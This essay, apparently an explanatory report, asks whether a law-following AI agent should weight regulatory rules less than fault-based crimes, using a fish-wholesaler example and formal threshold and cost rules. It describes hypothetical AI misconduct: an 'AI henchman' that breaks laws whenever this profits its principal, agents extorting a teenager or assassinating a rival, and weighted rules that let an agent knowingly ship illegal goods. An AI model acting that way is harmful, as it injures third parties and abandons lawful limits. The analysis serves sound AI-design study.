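# Should Law-Following AI Give Some Laws Less Weight? Moral Authority versus Equal Deference to Enacted Law

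## What law-following AI is and why the weight of a law matters

A law-following AI is an AI agent designed to refuse to follow illegal orders or use illegal means, even when its principal wants it to. An AI agent is a system that can answer questions and also act through a computer, for example by searching the web, sending messages, placing orders or moving money. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Its operator is the business or person that deploys it and sets its instructions. A small firm that runs its own agent is both principal and operator. Law-following AI is part of a wider field that *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) calls legal alignment, which studies how to design AI agents that follow legal rules and principles.

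The definition of law-following AI leaves the designer to decide how much weight each law gets. Legal systems prohibit murder and fraud, but they also contain many rules about permits, labels and forms. Uniform deference gives every valid enacted law the same weight in the agent's decisions. Authority weighting bases a law's weight on its judged moral authority, so regulatory prohibitions usually count for less.

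### The proposal and its stated limits

*Law-Following AI*, a 2025 Fordham Law Review article by four legal scholars, including O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, is the fullest statement of the idea. It starts with a loyal agent, which consistently acts for its principal's benefit according to instructions. Loyalty alone does not determine what the agent does when breaking the law would serve the principal. A law-following agent refuses, while what the article calls an "AI henchman" treats the prohibition as one more drawback to weigh against the gain.

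An AI henchman would still obey the law much of the time. The paper compares it to a drug smuggler who keeps to the speed limit because a traffic stop with drugs in the car would be far worse than arriving a few minutes late. But it would obey only while doing so was advantageous, and it would lack several of the restraints on human accomplices. For example, it has no selfish reason to trade evidence against its principal for a lighter sentence, and its memory may be erasable. The paper predicts healthy demand for such agents, since every built-in legal constraint is, for the customer, "a tax on the principal's goals".

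Proponents of law-following AI rest much of their case on two scenarios. In one, criminals run an AI agent in an online chat group, where it finds a 16-year-old whose $1,000 of cryptocurrency has grown to more than $100,000. It fabricates compromising images of him and uses them to extort 90 percent of the cryptocurrency. In the other, a president orders a team of military AI agents to assassinate an election rival. Extortion and murder require a guilty mind, and almost everyone would condemn them even if no statute existed. The scenarios are therefore good reasons to want an agent that refuses grave crimes, but they offer little guidance about laws on permits and labels.

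The paper's argument from ordinary agency law applies more broadly. According to a legal encyclopaedia the paper quotes, a human agent has no duty to follow instructions that may expose the agent to "criminal, civil, or administrative sanctions", and administrative sanctions are the usual penalty for breaking regulations. The paper also cites the Delaware courts, which hold that a company director acts in bad faith by intending to violate "applicable positive law", with no exception for minor rules. Still, agency doctrine mostly permits the agent to refuse. It does not specify how firmly a designer should make an AI agent refuse in each kind of case.

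*Law-Following AI: Designing AI Agents to Obey Human Laws* does "not necessarily advocate that AI agents must perfectly obey literally every law", though it is sometimes read that way. It leaves open which laws should bind AI agents, but suggests that central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs) are much more important than niche areas. It matters far more that an agent refrain from murder, and follow the Constitution when it acts with government authority, than that it refrain from jaywalking. Requiring obedience to every law might well be too burdensome. The paper also suggests that, for at least some laws, agents should probably sometimes be able to take actions they predict may be unlawful, because it can be hard to predict how a law applies to particular facts and because legal systems probably need some disobedience in order to evolve.

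The published version of *Law-Following AI* (2025) is slightly more cautious than the draft that the Institute for Law & AI posted beforehand. The draft said flatly that law-following agents should be permitted to run some legal risk, while the published article is only "open to the possibility". O'Keefe had already limited the idea when he first sketched it in a series of informal posts in 2022. He defined it as compliance with some defined set of human-made rules, and he told a critic that he did not argue for following all laws.

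The case for law-following is also stronger for some principals than for others. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) insist on it for agents that exercise the government's most coercive domestic powers, such as surveillance, prosecution and incarceration. They think it is clearly preferable for private businesses, but do not say the law should require it. The question of how much weight to give a law still arises in business, because AI companies already instruct their agents to follow the law, and someone has to decide what that instruction covers.

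Scope is which laws bind the agent, rigour is how much risk of illegality it may run, and weight is whether some of the binding laws count for less than others. O'Keefe and his co-authors leave scope and rigour open and do not treat weight as a separate question, though a rigour that varies from law to law comes close to it. Giving law priority over instructions does not imply that all laws are equal. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) describes the proposal as making legal compliance a "superordinate" design objective, one that ranks above the agent's other aims, but a designer who accepts that ranking must still decide how laws rank against one another.

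### Two shipments of fish

Suppose a seafood wholesaler deploys an AI agent to buy from boats and importers, write product descriptions, invoice restaurants and book lorries. The wholesaler is both principal and operator. A restaurant orders red snapper, but the wholesaler has only tilapia, a much cheaper fish. The sales manager tells the agent to sell the tilapia as red snapper. This would be fraud, because the agent knows from the supplier's invoice that the fish is tilapia, and the restaurant would pay for snapper it did not get.

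On another morning, the cold store holds fish shorter than the legal minimum. Under a rule invented for this example, shipping fish of that species below a stated length is an offence, whatever the shipper knew or intended. The manager tells the agent to ship the fish anyway. The restaurant would receive what it ordered, accurately described. Both instructions are illegal, but a reader may already feel that they are illegal in somewhat different ways.

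Strictly speaking, current law imposes duties on persons, so the wholesaler and perhaps the manager would be the offenders. In *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, O'Keefe (2025) argues that legislatures should impose duties on AI agents directly. The alternative he considers is a convenient fiction that an agent "violates" a law if a human who did the same thing would have violated it. Either approach works for the two boxes of fish, but O'Keefe worries that the fiction will become harder to apply as agents come to act in ways no human could, such as dealing with hundreds of people at once.

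It is harder to say whether an agent can "know" anything. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest a possible rule that would treat an agent as knowing any information someone gives it while it works. By that standard, the agent with the invoice knows the fish is tilapia. They also suggest that the mental element could be ignored for many purposes, so that an agent complies with a law against deceptive business practices if it never makes false or misleading statements to obtain property. This is sensible as a safety measure, but it creates a problem for anyone who wants to weight laws, because without the mental element, fraud by an AI agent formally looks like an offence without fault. A design that sorts laws by fault therefore has to use the offence as legislators defined it for humans.

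### Fault, regulation and wrongness

A fault-based crime is an offence that requires a guilty state of mind such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. Fraud is one, so an honest mix-up between two crates is not fraud. The requirement is not always written in the statute. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), the U.S. Supreme Court held that criminal intent was essential to an offence under a federal statute on stealing or knowingly converting government property, and that leaving intent out of the text did not remove the requirement. A program that sorted offences by searching their text for words like "knowingly" would therefore make mistakes.

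Strict liability is liability for doing a prohibited act, whatever the actor knew or intended. In an example from EBSCO, a reference publisher, someone who sells to a minor is liable even if they sincerely believed the buyer was old enough, and even if the buyer lied. Legislatures began creating such offences in the nineteenth century. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Mistaken Belief That All Strict Liability Crimes Are Morally Objectionable*, the theory was that industrialisation had produced widespread harms for which civil lawsuits could not adequately compensate people. *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), reproduced in Open Casebook's *Federal Criminal Law*, is a well-known American case involving a business similar to the fish wholesaler. The Buffalo Pharmacal Company bought drugs from manufacturers, repacked them under its own label and shipped them across state lines.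 The government charged the company and its president under federal food and drug law, and the Supreme Court upheld the president's conviction without proof that he knew anything was wrong with the shipments.

A regulatory offence is a breach of a rule made to manage an activity, such as a licensing, safety or reporting rule. Such breaches are often punishable without fault, which is why people tend to confuse regulatory offences with no-fault offences.

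Lawyers also have an older pair of terms, which concerns morality more than proof. Conduct is *malum in se*, wrong in itself, if it is morally wrong independently of the law. It is *malum prohibitum*, wrong because prohibited, if it is not wrong independently of the law and the law's existence, content or operation is an essential part of why anyone would call it wrong. These definitions are close to those in Lee and Sarch's *The Moral Prerequisites of the Criminal Law*. An act can be wrong in itself even if a statute first made it possible. Nobody could lie on an income tax form before legislators created the forms, yet lying on one is wrong in itself because lying was already wrong. By contrast, a business's failure to report cash transactions over $10,000 is wrong because prohibited, since few people would have worked out for themselves that a business must report them. The distinction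 also once limited the English king's constitutional powers. He could grant exceptions to offences that were merely prohibited, since in theory he had created them, but he could not authorise anyone to commit a wrong in itself.

These classifications only partly overlap. Lee and Sarch describe Rhea, a fictional chemist who disposes of hazardous waste with complete safety but never bothers to get the required permit. American law makes it a crime to *knowingly* dispose of listed waste without a permit, with up to five years in prison and fines of up to $50,000 for each day of violation. Rhea's offence is regulatory, requires knowledge, carries a heavy penalty, and may involve no moral wrong apart from the law. It is not unusual for a regulatory offence to require knowledge. In a 1971 case on a regulation about shipping dangerous materials, the U.S. Supreme Court said that liability was not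 strict but required knowledge of the shipment. In a 1985 food-stamp case, the Court went further and required proof that the defendant knew the conduct was illegal.

The overlap is incomplete in the other direction too. Strict liability may apply to only one element of an offence, as the criminal law textbook chapter *General Principles* explains, and that offence can be a very serious crime. Statutory rape is the standard example, since in many American states an honest mistake about the victim's age is no defence. Lee and Sarch point out that regulatory offences can also be wrong in themselves, as when a company disposes of waste in a way that causes harm.

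| Offence | Needs a guilty mind? | Part of a regulatory scheme? | Wrong apart from the law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling tilapia as red snapper | Yes | No | Yes |
| Shipping undersized fish (invented rule) | No | Yes | Arguably not |
| Disposing of hazardous waste safely but without a permit | Yes, knowledge | Yes | Arguably not |
| Shipping adulterated medicine | No | Yes | Yes, if the shipper knows of the danger |
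| Statutory rape, in many American states | Not as to age | No | Yes |

"Regulatory prohibitions count for less than fault-based crimes" is therefore not yet a specification. Rhea's offence falls on both sides of it.

Under strict liability, a prosecutor need not prove that the defendant knew or intended anything wrong, and the usual complaint is that this catches people who did nothing blameworthy. But an AI agent that has measured a box of fish and found them shorter than the law allows would be breaking the rule knowingly if it shipped them. Any unfairness in convicting an unwitting shipper is no reason to let a knowing one go ahead.

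### Moral authority and seriousness

A law's moral authority is its claim to be obeyed, while the seriousness of a breach is the harm it does. Comparing murder with jaywalking doesn't show which of the two should guide an AI agent, because the law against murder has a stronger claim to be obeyed and breaking it also does more harm.

Acts that are wrong because they are prohibited can still do serious harm. Lee and Sarch include driving on the wrong side of the road among such acts. The choice of left or right is arbitrary, but once a country has chosen, ignoring the choice can kill people. In the fish trade, a strict-liability hygiene rule might be the only thing preventing a bad consignment from making a dining room full of customers sick, while a false label on one cheap fillet might cost the buyer very little. An agent that weighted laws only by whether the conduct was wrong in itself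 could take the poisoning risk less seriously than the false label. A designer can guard against this under either design by counting expected harm separately. The designs differ over the authority of the law itself.

That authority could come from a law's content, because the conduct it forbids is wrong anyway. It could also come from the law's origin, because a legitimate legislature enacted it through a fair procedure. In that case, the size limit has as much authority as the law against fraud. Much of the disagreement between the two designs is about which source of authority an AI agent should use to decide how much weight a law gets.

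### The case for each design

The best short argument for uniform deference is that neither an AI agent nor the company that trained it has a mandate to decide which enacted laws deserve less respect. Aligning AI to law is appealing partly because democratically enacted law is a more legitimate constraint than a developer's own values, and giving some laws less weight on moral grounds lets those values back in. Uniform deference also need not mean perfect obedience. A designer who finds it too burdensome can shorten the list of laws the agent must follow, or let the agent take somewhat more legal risk with all of them, without ranking the remaining laws morally.

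The best short argument for authority weighting is that people who make and live under laws do not treat all laws alike, and an agent that treated them alike would change their effects. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report the concern that automated compliance could apply rarely enforced rules more aggressively than legislators ever intended. They add that drivers who support the traffic laws still tend to resent being caught for every breach. An agent that balked at Rhea's missing permit as firmly as at a fraud would give up useful work and, on the facts of her case, protect nobody. It might also drive customers towards henchmen, which would put both serious and trivial prohibitions at risk.

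Lee and Sarch offer a moral basis for treating the two kinds of law differently, but it supports the weighted design less than it first appears to. On the traditional view they examine, a criminal conviction expresses society's strongest condemnation, so the state should not criminalise conduct that is not morally wrong. This limit on what the state may punish does not imply that anyone may disregard the rule, let alone that an AI agent may do so for a paying client. Rhea is also a convenient example because the reader knows for certain that her methods are safe. The permit exists partly because officials do not know this and cannot easily tell her from a less careful but equally confident chemist.

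The wholesaler's agent refuses to write the false label under both designs, but the designs can differ on the undersized fish. Uniform deference gives the size limit as much weight in the agent's decision as the law against fraud. Authority weighting still counts the limit against shipping but gives it less weight, so a good enough commercial reason, or enough doubt about whether the rule applies, might lead the agent to send the box.

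## Writing the two designs as decision rules

Whether the wholesaler's agent ships the undersized fish depends partly on the weight of the size limit. It also depends on how sure the agent is that the fish are too short, and on whether profit can count against the law at all. A developer has to put values on all of this before either design can run. Five quantities are enough:

- *p* is the probability that the action is illegal.
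- *w* is the authority weight, a number between 0 and 1 by which the agent multiplies the force of a law.
- *t* is the legal-risk threshold, the highest probability of illegality at which the agent will still act when a law has full weight.
- *s* is the cost the designer assigns to a violation.
- *b* is the benefit of acting, in the same units as *s*.

A designer can combine them in two natural ways. Under the threshold rule, the agent acts only if *p* < *t*/*w*. Under the cost rule, it acts only if *b* > *w* × *p* × *s*. Uniform deference sets *w* = 1 for every law. Authority weighting might keep *w* = 1 for fraud and set *w* = 0.2 for the size limit, once the designer has a way to assign laws to classes. The numbers here and below are invented.

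### The threshold rule

Suppose *t* is 5%. An agent receives a box of unmeasured fish from a boat that sometimes lands undersized ones. Based on the boat's record, the agent estimates a 15% chance that the fish are undersized. Under uniform deference the limit is 5%, so the agent holds the box. Under authority weighting the limit is 5% divided by 0.2, or 25%, so the agent ships it. If someone then measures the fish and finds them undersized, *p* rises to 1 and the agent refuses under both designs.

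That refusal depends on the weight not being too small. With *t* at 5% and a weight of 0.04, the limit is 125%, and even a violation that is certain falls below it. Any weight smaller than *t* has this effect, so a designer who wants low weights should cap the limit below 100%. A cap of 90%, for example, would also allow for misread rulers and for *p* rarely reaching exactly 1.

Dividing the threshold by a weight is the same as giving each law its own threshold. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest allowing some legal risk for at least some laws. A developer who does this and sets the threshold at 5% for fraud and 25% for the size limit has built the weighted agent, even without specifying *w*. Whether this is authority weighting depends on why the thresholds differ. If the fraud threshold is lower because fraud does more harm, the developer is responding to seriousness, which a supporter of uniform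 deference can accept.

It is hard to set this rule without considering how serious each violation would be. Since *w* cannot exceed 1, *t* must be low enough for the gravest law on the list, and nobody would want an agent that accepts a 4% chance of committing murder. But if the designer lowers *t* to 0.1% and keeps every weight at 1, the agent must hold any fish whose length it is less than 99.9% sure about. This is probably the best practical argument for unequal thresholds, but it rests on harm and does not show that the size limit deserves less respect.

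A fixed threshold has another weakness. Two acts can each carry a risk below the threshold even though their combined risk exceeds it. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, identified this problem in moral theories that forbid some acts whatever the consequences. Suppose two boxes each have an independent 4% chance of being undersized. With a threshold of 5%, the agent may ship either one. But the chance that at least one is undersized is 1 − 0.96², or about 7.8%, so the agent may not ship both as a single order. With seventeen such boxes, the chance is slightly over half. The designer therefore has to say whether *p* applies to a box, an order or a day's trade, and this choice can matter as much as the threshold.

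### The cost rule

Now suppose a violation counts as a loss of 1,000 and the sale as a gain of 300. If the agent knows the fish are undersized, it refuses to ship them under uniform deference, because the loss exceeds the gain. Under authority weighting, the loss is 0.2 × 1,000, or 200, which is less than the gain, so the agent knowingly breaks the law. For the unmeasured box, with *p* at 15%, the expected loss is only 150 before any weighting, so the agent ships it under either design.

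| Rule | Weight of the size limit | 15% chance of being undersized | Known to be undersized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, *t* = 5% | 1 | Holds (limit 5%) | Refuses |
| Threshold, *t* = 5% | 0.2 | Ships (limit 25%) | Refuses |
| Cost, *s* = 1,000, *b* = 300 | 1 | Ships (cost 150) | Refuses (cost 1,000) |
| Cost, *s* = 1,000, *b* = 300 | 0.2 | Ships (cost 30) | Ships (cost 200) |

With equal weights, the agent is laxer about the unmeasured box under a cost rule than under a threshold, so equal weights alone do not make an agent strict. At a benefit of 1,100, the agent with equal weights and a cost rule would knowingly ship the undersized fish. It would also sell tilapia as red snapper, since fraud has the same weight and here the same cost. Someone who asks for uniform deference because they want a law-abiding agent has to ask for a strict rule as well.

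The cost rule can be rearranged as *p* < *b*/(*w* × *s*), a threshold that rises with the profit. For the 300 sale, the limit is 30% with full weight. With a weight of 0.2 it is 150%, so the rule would allow the sale however strong the evidence against the box. The rule does avoid the problem of the two boxes, because expected costs add up in the same way as benefits, so it doesn't matter how the agent groups its shipments.

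The cost rule applies expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under uncertainty, which weights each possible outcome by its probability. Computer scientists have used similar rules. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents (Full Edition)* (2017) describes software agents that assign utilities to their goals and to the norms they are subject to, and that may violate a norm that would otherwise block an important goal. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) sets out minimum-violation synthesis, in which the designer gives each rule a penalty and the system looks for the behaviour with the lowest total penalty. The book's example is a self-driving car that must avoid collisions, stay on the road, keep clear of other vehicles and stay in lane.

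The driving example supports weighting less than it seems to. A car at speed may have no option that satisfies every rule, so its designer has to decide which rule it should break. The wholesaler's agent can nearly always comply by leaving the fish where they are. In its case, the size limit competes with a sale rather than another law. A designer could rank laws for cases where they conflict with each other without letting a sale override any of them.

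The cost rule also resembles the AI henchman, the agent that breaks the law whenever doing so benefits its principal. The formula is the same for both, but *s* measures different things. For a henchman, *s* is the principal's expected loss, the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. For a law-following agent, *s* must be a cost of the violation itself, which stays the same when no inspector is on duty. A developer who estimates *s* from penalty tables and inspection rates will therefore build a henchman.

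### Tolerating doubt and licensing known violations

Under either rule, the weighted agent ships a box it should not have shipped. The threshold rule lets it ship a box that may turn out to be undersized, whereas the cost rule lets it ship one even after it has measured the box and found it undersized.

These rules differ in whether measuring the shipment can change the agent's decision. Under the weighted threshold, the agent ships when the chance of a violation is 15% but refuses once it is sure of one. Under the weighted cost rule with a benefit of 300, the agent ships whatever the measurement shows, because a violation costs at most 200, so the size limit acts only as a charge on the shipment.

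Tolerating doubt is far milder than tolerating known violations. Anyone who trades in fish accepts some chance that a box contains a short one, and a wholesaler that accepted none would have to close. O'Keefe and his co-authors allow legal risk mainly because it is hard to predict how a law applies, which supports only tolerating doubt. Their point that disobedience can help the law evolve could in principle cover known violations, but it fits this one poorly, because an agent that ships undersized fish for a profit of 300 is not challenging the limit in court or giving anyone a reason to repeal it.

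Still, the table does not show that a generous limit removes the agent's reason to check. At a limit of 5%, an agent that wants to complete the sale has to get the fish measured, but at 25% it can ship them unmeasured, and measuring could only lose the sale. If a designer raises the limit for some laws, the agent should have to make any easy checks first, so that *p* reflects the doubt that remains after a reasonable effort to remove it.

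### How strict liability changes the probability

The example has so far treated *p* as the chance that the fish are too short. That is correct only because the invented rule imposes strict liability. Suppose the rule instead made it an offence to ship fish *knowing* them to be undersized. The agent that puts the chance at 15% does not know that the fish are undersized, and an honest mistake about size would defeat the charge. The probability that the shipment is illegal would then be close to zero, even though the chance that the fish are too short is still 15%.

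So with *t* at 5% and equal weights, the agent ships the box under the knowledge version of the rule and holds it under the strict-liability version. In the strict-liability case, only better information about the fish can lower *p*, because the agent's state of mind is irrelevant. Many regulatory offences are strict-liability, so an agent that gives every law the same weight will hold more shipments under regulatory rules than under fault-based crimes. Supporters of authority weighting can fairly point out that equal weights do not produce equal caution. Supporters of uniform deference can reply that the legislature chose strict liability to make people in the trade more careful about these facts, and that an 80% discount undoes that choice.

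Offences for which recklessness is enough fall somewhere in between, since going ahead despite a known 15% risk may itself be the guilty state of mind.

The gap also depends on how the designer handles mental states. If the agent ignores the mental element, as O'Keefe and colleagues suggest for many purposes, it treats doubt about fraud the same way as doubt about fish sizes. If there is a 15% chance that a crate marked as snapper holds tilapia, an agent with equal weights holds both the crate and the unmeasured box, while a weighted agent holds the crate and ships the box. O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest a possible standard under which an agent commits the offence if a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harmful result. A reasonable person probably would not *expect* something with a 15% chance, so this standard would allow the agent to ship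 the crate. Because the standard puts a second threshold inside the definition of the offence, a developer who combined it with *t* would be tolerating doubt twice.

The agent also needs a way to estimate *p* when the doubt is about law. Suppose it is unclear whether the rule requires measuring a fish to the fork of its tail or to the tip. The agent could rely on its own reading, but O'Keefe and his co-authors worry that this might lead it to radically unorthodox conclusions. They find it more appealing for the agent to predict what a court would decide, leaving out the chance that someone bribes a judge, hides evidence, commits perjury or obtains a pardon. For the same reason, the agent should ignore the chance that nobody inspects the lorry, which affects punishment but not whether the shipment is legal. Prediction works badly for rules that seldom reach a court. O'Keefe and his co-authors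 make this point about rules that bind the executive branch, but it may well apply to minor regulations too, since few people litigate over them.

### An absolute bar with weights below it

Some designers will want a law-following agent that never weighs fraud or murder against profit but has more latitude with length limits. They could list core crimes that the agent must refuse to commit whatever the profit, and apply weights only to the remaining laws. With fraud on the list, the agent would not sell the tilapia as snapper for 1,100 or for a million.

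This design needs the list, a probability at which the bar takes effect, and a complete weighted rule for everything else. The probability is hard to choose, and Huemer explains why each option is unattractive. If the bar applies whenever the probability of a core crime is above zero, the agent can do almost nothing, since there is always a minute chance that a label is false. The cost rule has the same result when *s* is infinite, because any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinite. If the bar applies only when a core crime is certain, it almost never applies. A value in between brings back the problem of the two boxes.

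Huemer also considers forbidding only intentional wrongdoing as a way out. An agent can hardly rule out every false label, but perhaps it can rule out plans that depend on the buyer believing one. However, people may be wrong about their own intentions, so even this rule leaves some probability of intentional wrongdoing. The same problem is likely to arise for AI agents, whose developers have to infer intentions from instructions, training and records of the agent's reasoning. A ban on intentional crimes would also not cover the wholesaler that carelessly sends out contaminated fish.

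The other weak point is the edge of the list. The agent will never commit an offence just inside it, whatever the gain, while a similar offence just outside may have a weight of 0.2. The bar also doesn't affect laws that are not on the list. If the agent applies the cost rule to those laws, it will still accept 300 to ship fish it knows to be undersized. A designer who objects to that should apply the threshold rule to them instead.

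A different kind of bar depends on the reason for the violation instead of the type of law. In *PAVE*, Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) built simulated agents that decide whether to break traffic rules in emergencies. A language model scores the legitimacy of a violation from 1 to 100, based on whether compliance would cause real harm, whether the violation is as small as possible and whether a lawful alternative exists. If the score is below a threshold, the agent must comply, however large the benefit of breaking the rule. When a fire blocked the way out, the score was 78 and one agent crossed against the signal. At the same junction the next day, with no fire, the score was 18 and the agent waited. Without this check, the agents went back to failures like those of ordinary simulated agents.

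Applied to the wholesaler, such a gate would stop the known violation without ranking any laws, because losing a 300 sale is not an emergency and holding the box is a lawful alternative. But the evidence for the gate comes from a small simulated town, and the gate is an instruction in a prompt, so it works only when the model follows it. In the simulation, the model also chose each agent's threshold based on its personality, with lower values for risk-takers. That method makes much more sense for simulating a crowd than for running a company's shipping department.

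Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, offer another alternative to weights. Their "rulebook" for self-driving cars ranks rules by priority and scores how badly an outcome violates each one. A higher rule takes precedence however badly a lower one is violated, so the car crosses a double line to avoid a crash. In one of their examples, route length ranks last, so no saving in distance can justify leaving the lane.

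The wholesaler could rank its laws in the same way, with fraud above the size limit and revenue below both. The order of the laws would then matter only when they conflict. If the cold store broke down and the agent had to choose between letting undersized fish spoil in breach of a hygiene rule and moving them by lorry in breach of the size limit, it could move them. It would never ship them for the money. The ranking would still need a threshold for doubt, because placing law strictly above revenue would hold every box with any chance of being short. But a designer can treat some laws as less important than others without assigning a monetary value to any of them.

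### Equal weight with a graded response

The rules so far let the agent either ship or not ship. A designer could instead keep every weight at 1 and give the agent more responses. For example, the agent might proceed and record its reasons when *p* is below 5%, ask a human when *p* is between 5% and 50%, and refuse when *p* is above 50%.

*Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses a medical example that shows why a middle option can be worth having. A doctor has three drugs for a minor skin complaint. One will certainly bring partial relief. Of the other two, one is a complete cure and one is fatal, and she cannot tell which is which. If a cure is worth 100, death −100 and partial relief 90, each of the two uncertain drugs has an expected value of 0 and the safe drug has 90. She should prescribe the safe drug even though she knows it is not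 the best of the three. Asking someone to measure the fish is a similar middle option. It delays the order, so it is never the ideal result, but it avoids both an illegal shipment and a pointless refusal.

Allowing a graded response can improve results considerably. Suppose an agent has 100 unmeasured boxes, each with a 15% chance of being undersized. Under the threshold rule with equal weights, it holds all 100, about 85 of which are legal. With a weight of 0.2, it ships all 100, about 15 of which are illegal. With a graded response, it has all 100 measured, ships about 85 and refuses the rest, though this requires the labour of measuring. Much of the apparent need to give regulatory rules less weight comes from allowing the agent only two responses.

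*Learning When Not to Decide* (2026) makes the related argument that AI systems in benefits offices should identify missing facts before reaching a decision. It cites Michigan's automated unemployment system, which in 2015 falsely accused more than 20,000 residents of fraud without adequate evidence. Many lost wages or tax refunds before the errors were discovered.

The design needs well-calibrated probabilities, since an agent that reports 3% when the true probability is 15% won't ask when it should. It also needs the right person to answer. A worker with a ruler can say how long the fish are, and a lawyer or the fisheries agency may be able to say where the tail ends. The sales manager can only say that the customer is waiting, which doesn't affect the probability of a violation. If the manager's approval is enough to release the box, the design allows known violations. The answer should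 be able to change *p* but not the cut-offs.

Asking for permission fails when nobody is available to answer. Boeglin (2026), in *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law*, discusses ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI designed to request permission before taking consequential actions. He thinks this may be wise for an early product, but that real-time input will not always be possible and that assistants cannot keep asking constantly in the long run if they are to be useful. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that an agent should consult human lawyers in some situations, but warn that doing so for every legal question would dramatically reduce its efficiency. The designer therefore has to decide what the agent does when no answer comes. Holding the box by default applies the strict 5% threshold, while shipping it makes the effective threshold 50%. Recording has a similar weakness, because a log does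 not restrain the agent if nobody reads it.

### Published proposals for a threshold

The literature on law-following AI does not appear to contain a value for *t*. The 2025 workshop on the subject said only that agents should probably not have to obey "perfectly", at least for many laws. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) lists "assurance level" as a choice designers must make, with two options, probabilistic specifications and formal guarantees. A legal-risk threshold is one kind of probabilistic specification, but a specification could also limit the share of an agent's actions that are illegal. The two limits can differ widely. An agent with a 5% limit on the legal risk of each action might break the law in one action in a thousand if most of its work raises no legal doubt.

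Older research on software agents is more formal but deals with a different problem. According to *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024), most designs block any action that violates a norm, while a few label such actions and let the agent decide later whether to take them. Blocking works when the program can tell for certain whether an action breaks the norm, but the wholesaler's agent cannot tell this with an unmeasured box.

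Without a published figure, a designer can still work out what a proposed threshold implies. When *w* is 1, the two rules agree if *t* = *b*/*s*. A 5% threshold therefore treats a violation as 20 times as bad as the sale is good, or 6,000 for a sale worth 300. Raising the threshold to 25% for the size rule lowers this to 1,200. It is probably easier to debate whether 1,200 is a sensible measure of how bad it is to sell a box of undersized fish than whether the law on fish sizes has one-fifth of the authority of the law on fraud.

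## Sorting laws by moral content, and where the line fails

Giving the law on fish sizes one-fifth of the authority of the law on fraud requires first putting the two laws in different classes. That seems easy with the wholesaler's two shipments because they are close to the extremes. An agent that runs a business will meet many laws that are harder to classify.

### Four tests and six offences

A designer could ask whether the conduct would be wrong apart from the law, whether the offence requires fault, who wrote the rule, or how much stigma a conviction carries. The table gives answers for the two fish cases and four other offences, mostly under American law. In the size-limit case, which is still invented, a statute makes it an offence to ship undersized fish and the fisheries agency sets the minimum lengths.

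| Offence | Wrong apart from the law? | Fault required? | Who wrote it? | Stigma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling tilapia as red snapper | Yes | Yes | Legislature | High |
| Shipping undersized fish | Arguably not | No | Legislature, with lengths set by an agency | Low |
| Practising medicine without a licence | Depends on competence | Varies by state | Legislature | Depends on the case |
| Possessing illegal drugs | Disputed | Usually, knowledge | Legislature, with agency additions to the list of drugs | Depends on the drug |
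| Discharging pollution into a river | Depends on the harm | Depends on the charge | Legislature, with limits in agency permits | Depends on the harm |
| Insider trading | Disputed | Yes | Agency and courts | High |

Asking whether conduct is wrong apart from the law gives a clear answer in the tilapia case. It also works for some laws that include morally irrelevant details. American wire fraud requires the use of wire, radio or television communications, but Lee and Sarch treat that element as incidental, because the fraud is what makes the conduct wrong. An agent that emails a false invoice acts just as wrongly as one that mails it.

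Laws against practising medicine without a licence are harder to sort. An impostor who operates on patients wrongs them whether or not a licensing law exists, while a skilled surgeon whose licence lapsed last week may harm nobody. Insider trading, which roughly means trading shares on confidential information in breach of a duty, is harder still. Berman, in *On the Moral Structure of White Collar Crime*, cites it as an offence whose critics and supporters cannot agree on why the core conduct is a crime.

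It is not always clear what counts as fraud, too. *Six Questions About Overcriminalization* (Husak, 2022) relies on an account by the criminal law scholar Samuel Buell, in which a deceptive statement may be fraud if the market's norms would not have led the other party to guard against it. No restaurant expects a box marked snapper to contain tilapia. But whether a wholesaler may call fish "local" when the boat landed it 150 miles away depends on what buyers in the trade take the word to mean.

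A fault test sorts the same offences differently. The U.S. Clean Water Act makes it a felony to breach a discharge permit knowingly and a misdemeanour to do so negligently, and it also allows civil penalties without proof of fault. A leak from one pipe could fall into either class, depending on who knew about it and what the government chose to charge. Fault does not separate crimes from other wrongs either, because some non-criminal wrongs also require a guilty mind, as Kleinfeld (2022) points out.

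Many offences are written partly by a legislature and partly by an agency, so sorting rules by their source is less objective than it looks, even though anyone can look up who wrote them. Youngjae Lee (2021), who is not the Lee of Lee and Sarch, describes the usual American arrangement in *Mala Prohibita and Proportionality*. A statute authorises an agency to write regulations and makes some violations of them crimes. Fissell (2019) notes in *Nondelegation and Criminal Law* that courts rarely enforce the doctrines that forbid legislatures to delegate their power, even when the delegation creates new crimes.

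The source test also gives some odd results. American insider-trading law grew out of a securities agency's 1942 rule, which does not mention insider trading, and court decisions interpreting it. A wilful violation can lead to 20 years in prison. An AI designed to give agency rules less weight would discount this one, but would give full weight to a state statute against practising medicine with a lapsed licence.

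American immigration law already uses something like the stigma test, because the government can deport some non-citizens for crimes involving "moral turpitude". Youngjae Lee describes how federal appeals courts disagree about whether a sex offender's failure to register with the authorities is such a crime. The Eighth Circuit said it is, because the offender knowingly evades a rule that protects vulnerable people. The Third, Fourth and Tenth Circuits disagreed, and the Fourth saw no moral value at stake "beyond the duty to obey the law". If experienced judges who have heard full legal argument disagree about one offence, an AI model sorting thousands of them will probably produce many contestable answers.

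Stigma also changes over time. By Husak's count in 2022, 19 states allowed recreational marijuana, although federal law still prohibited it. Oregon had decriminalised small quantities of all drugs, a policy it reversed in 2024. If developers had set the weights an agent gives to laws in one of those years, the weights could have been out of date within a few years.

### Blackstone and purely penal laws

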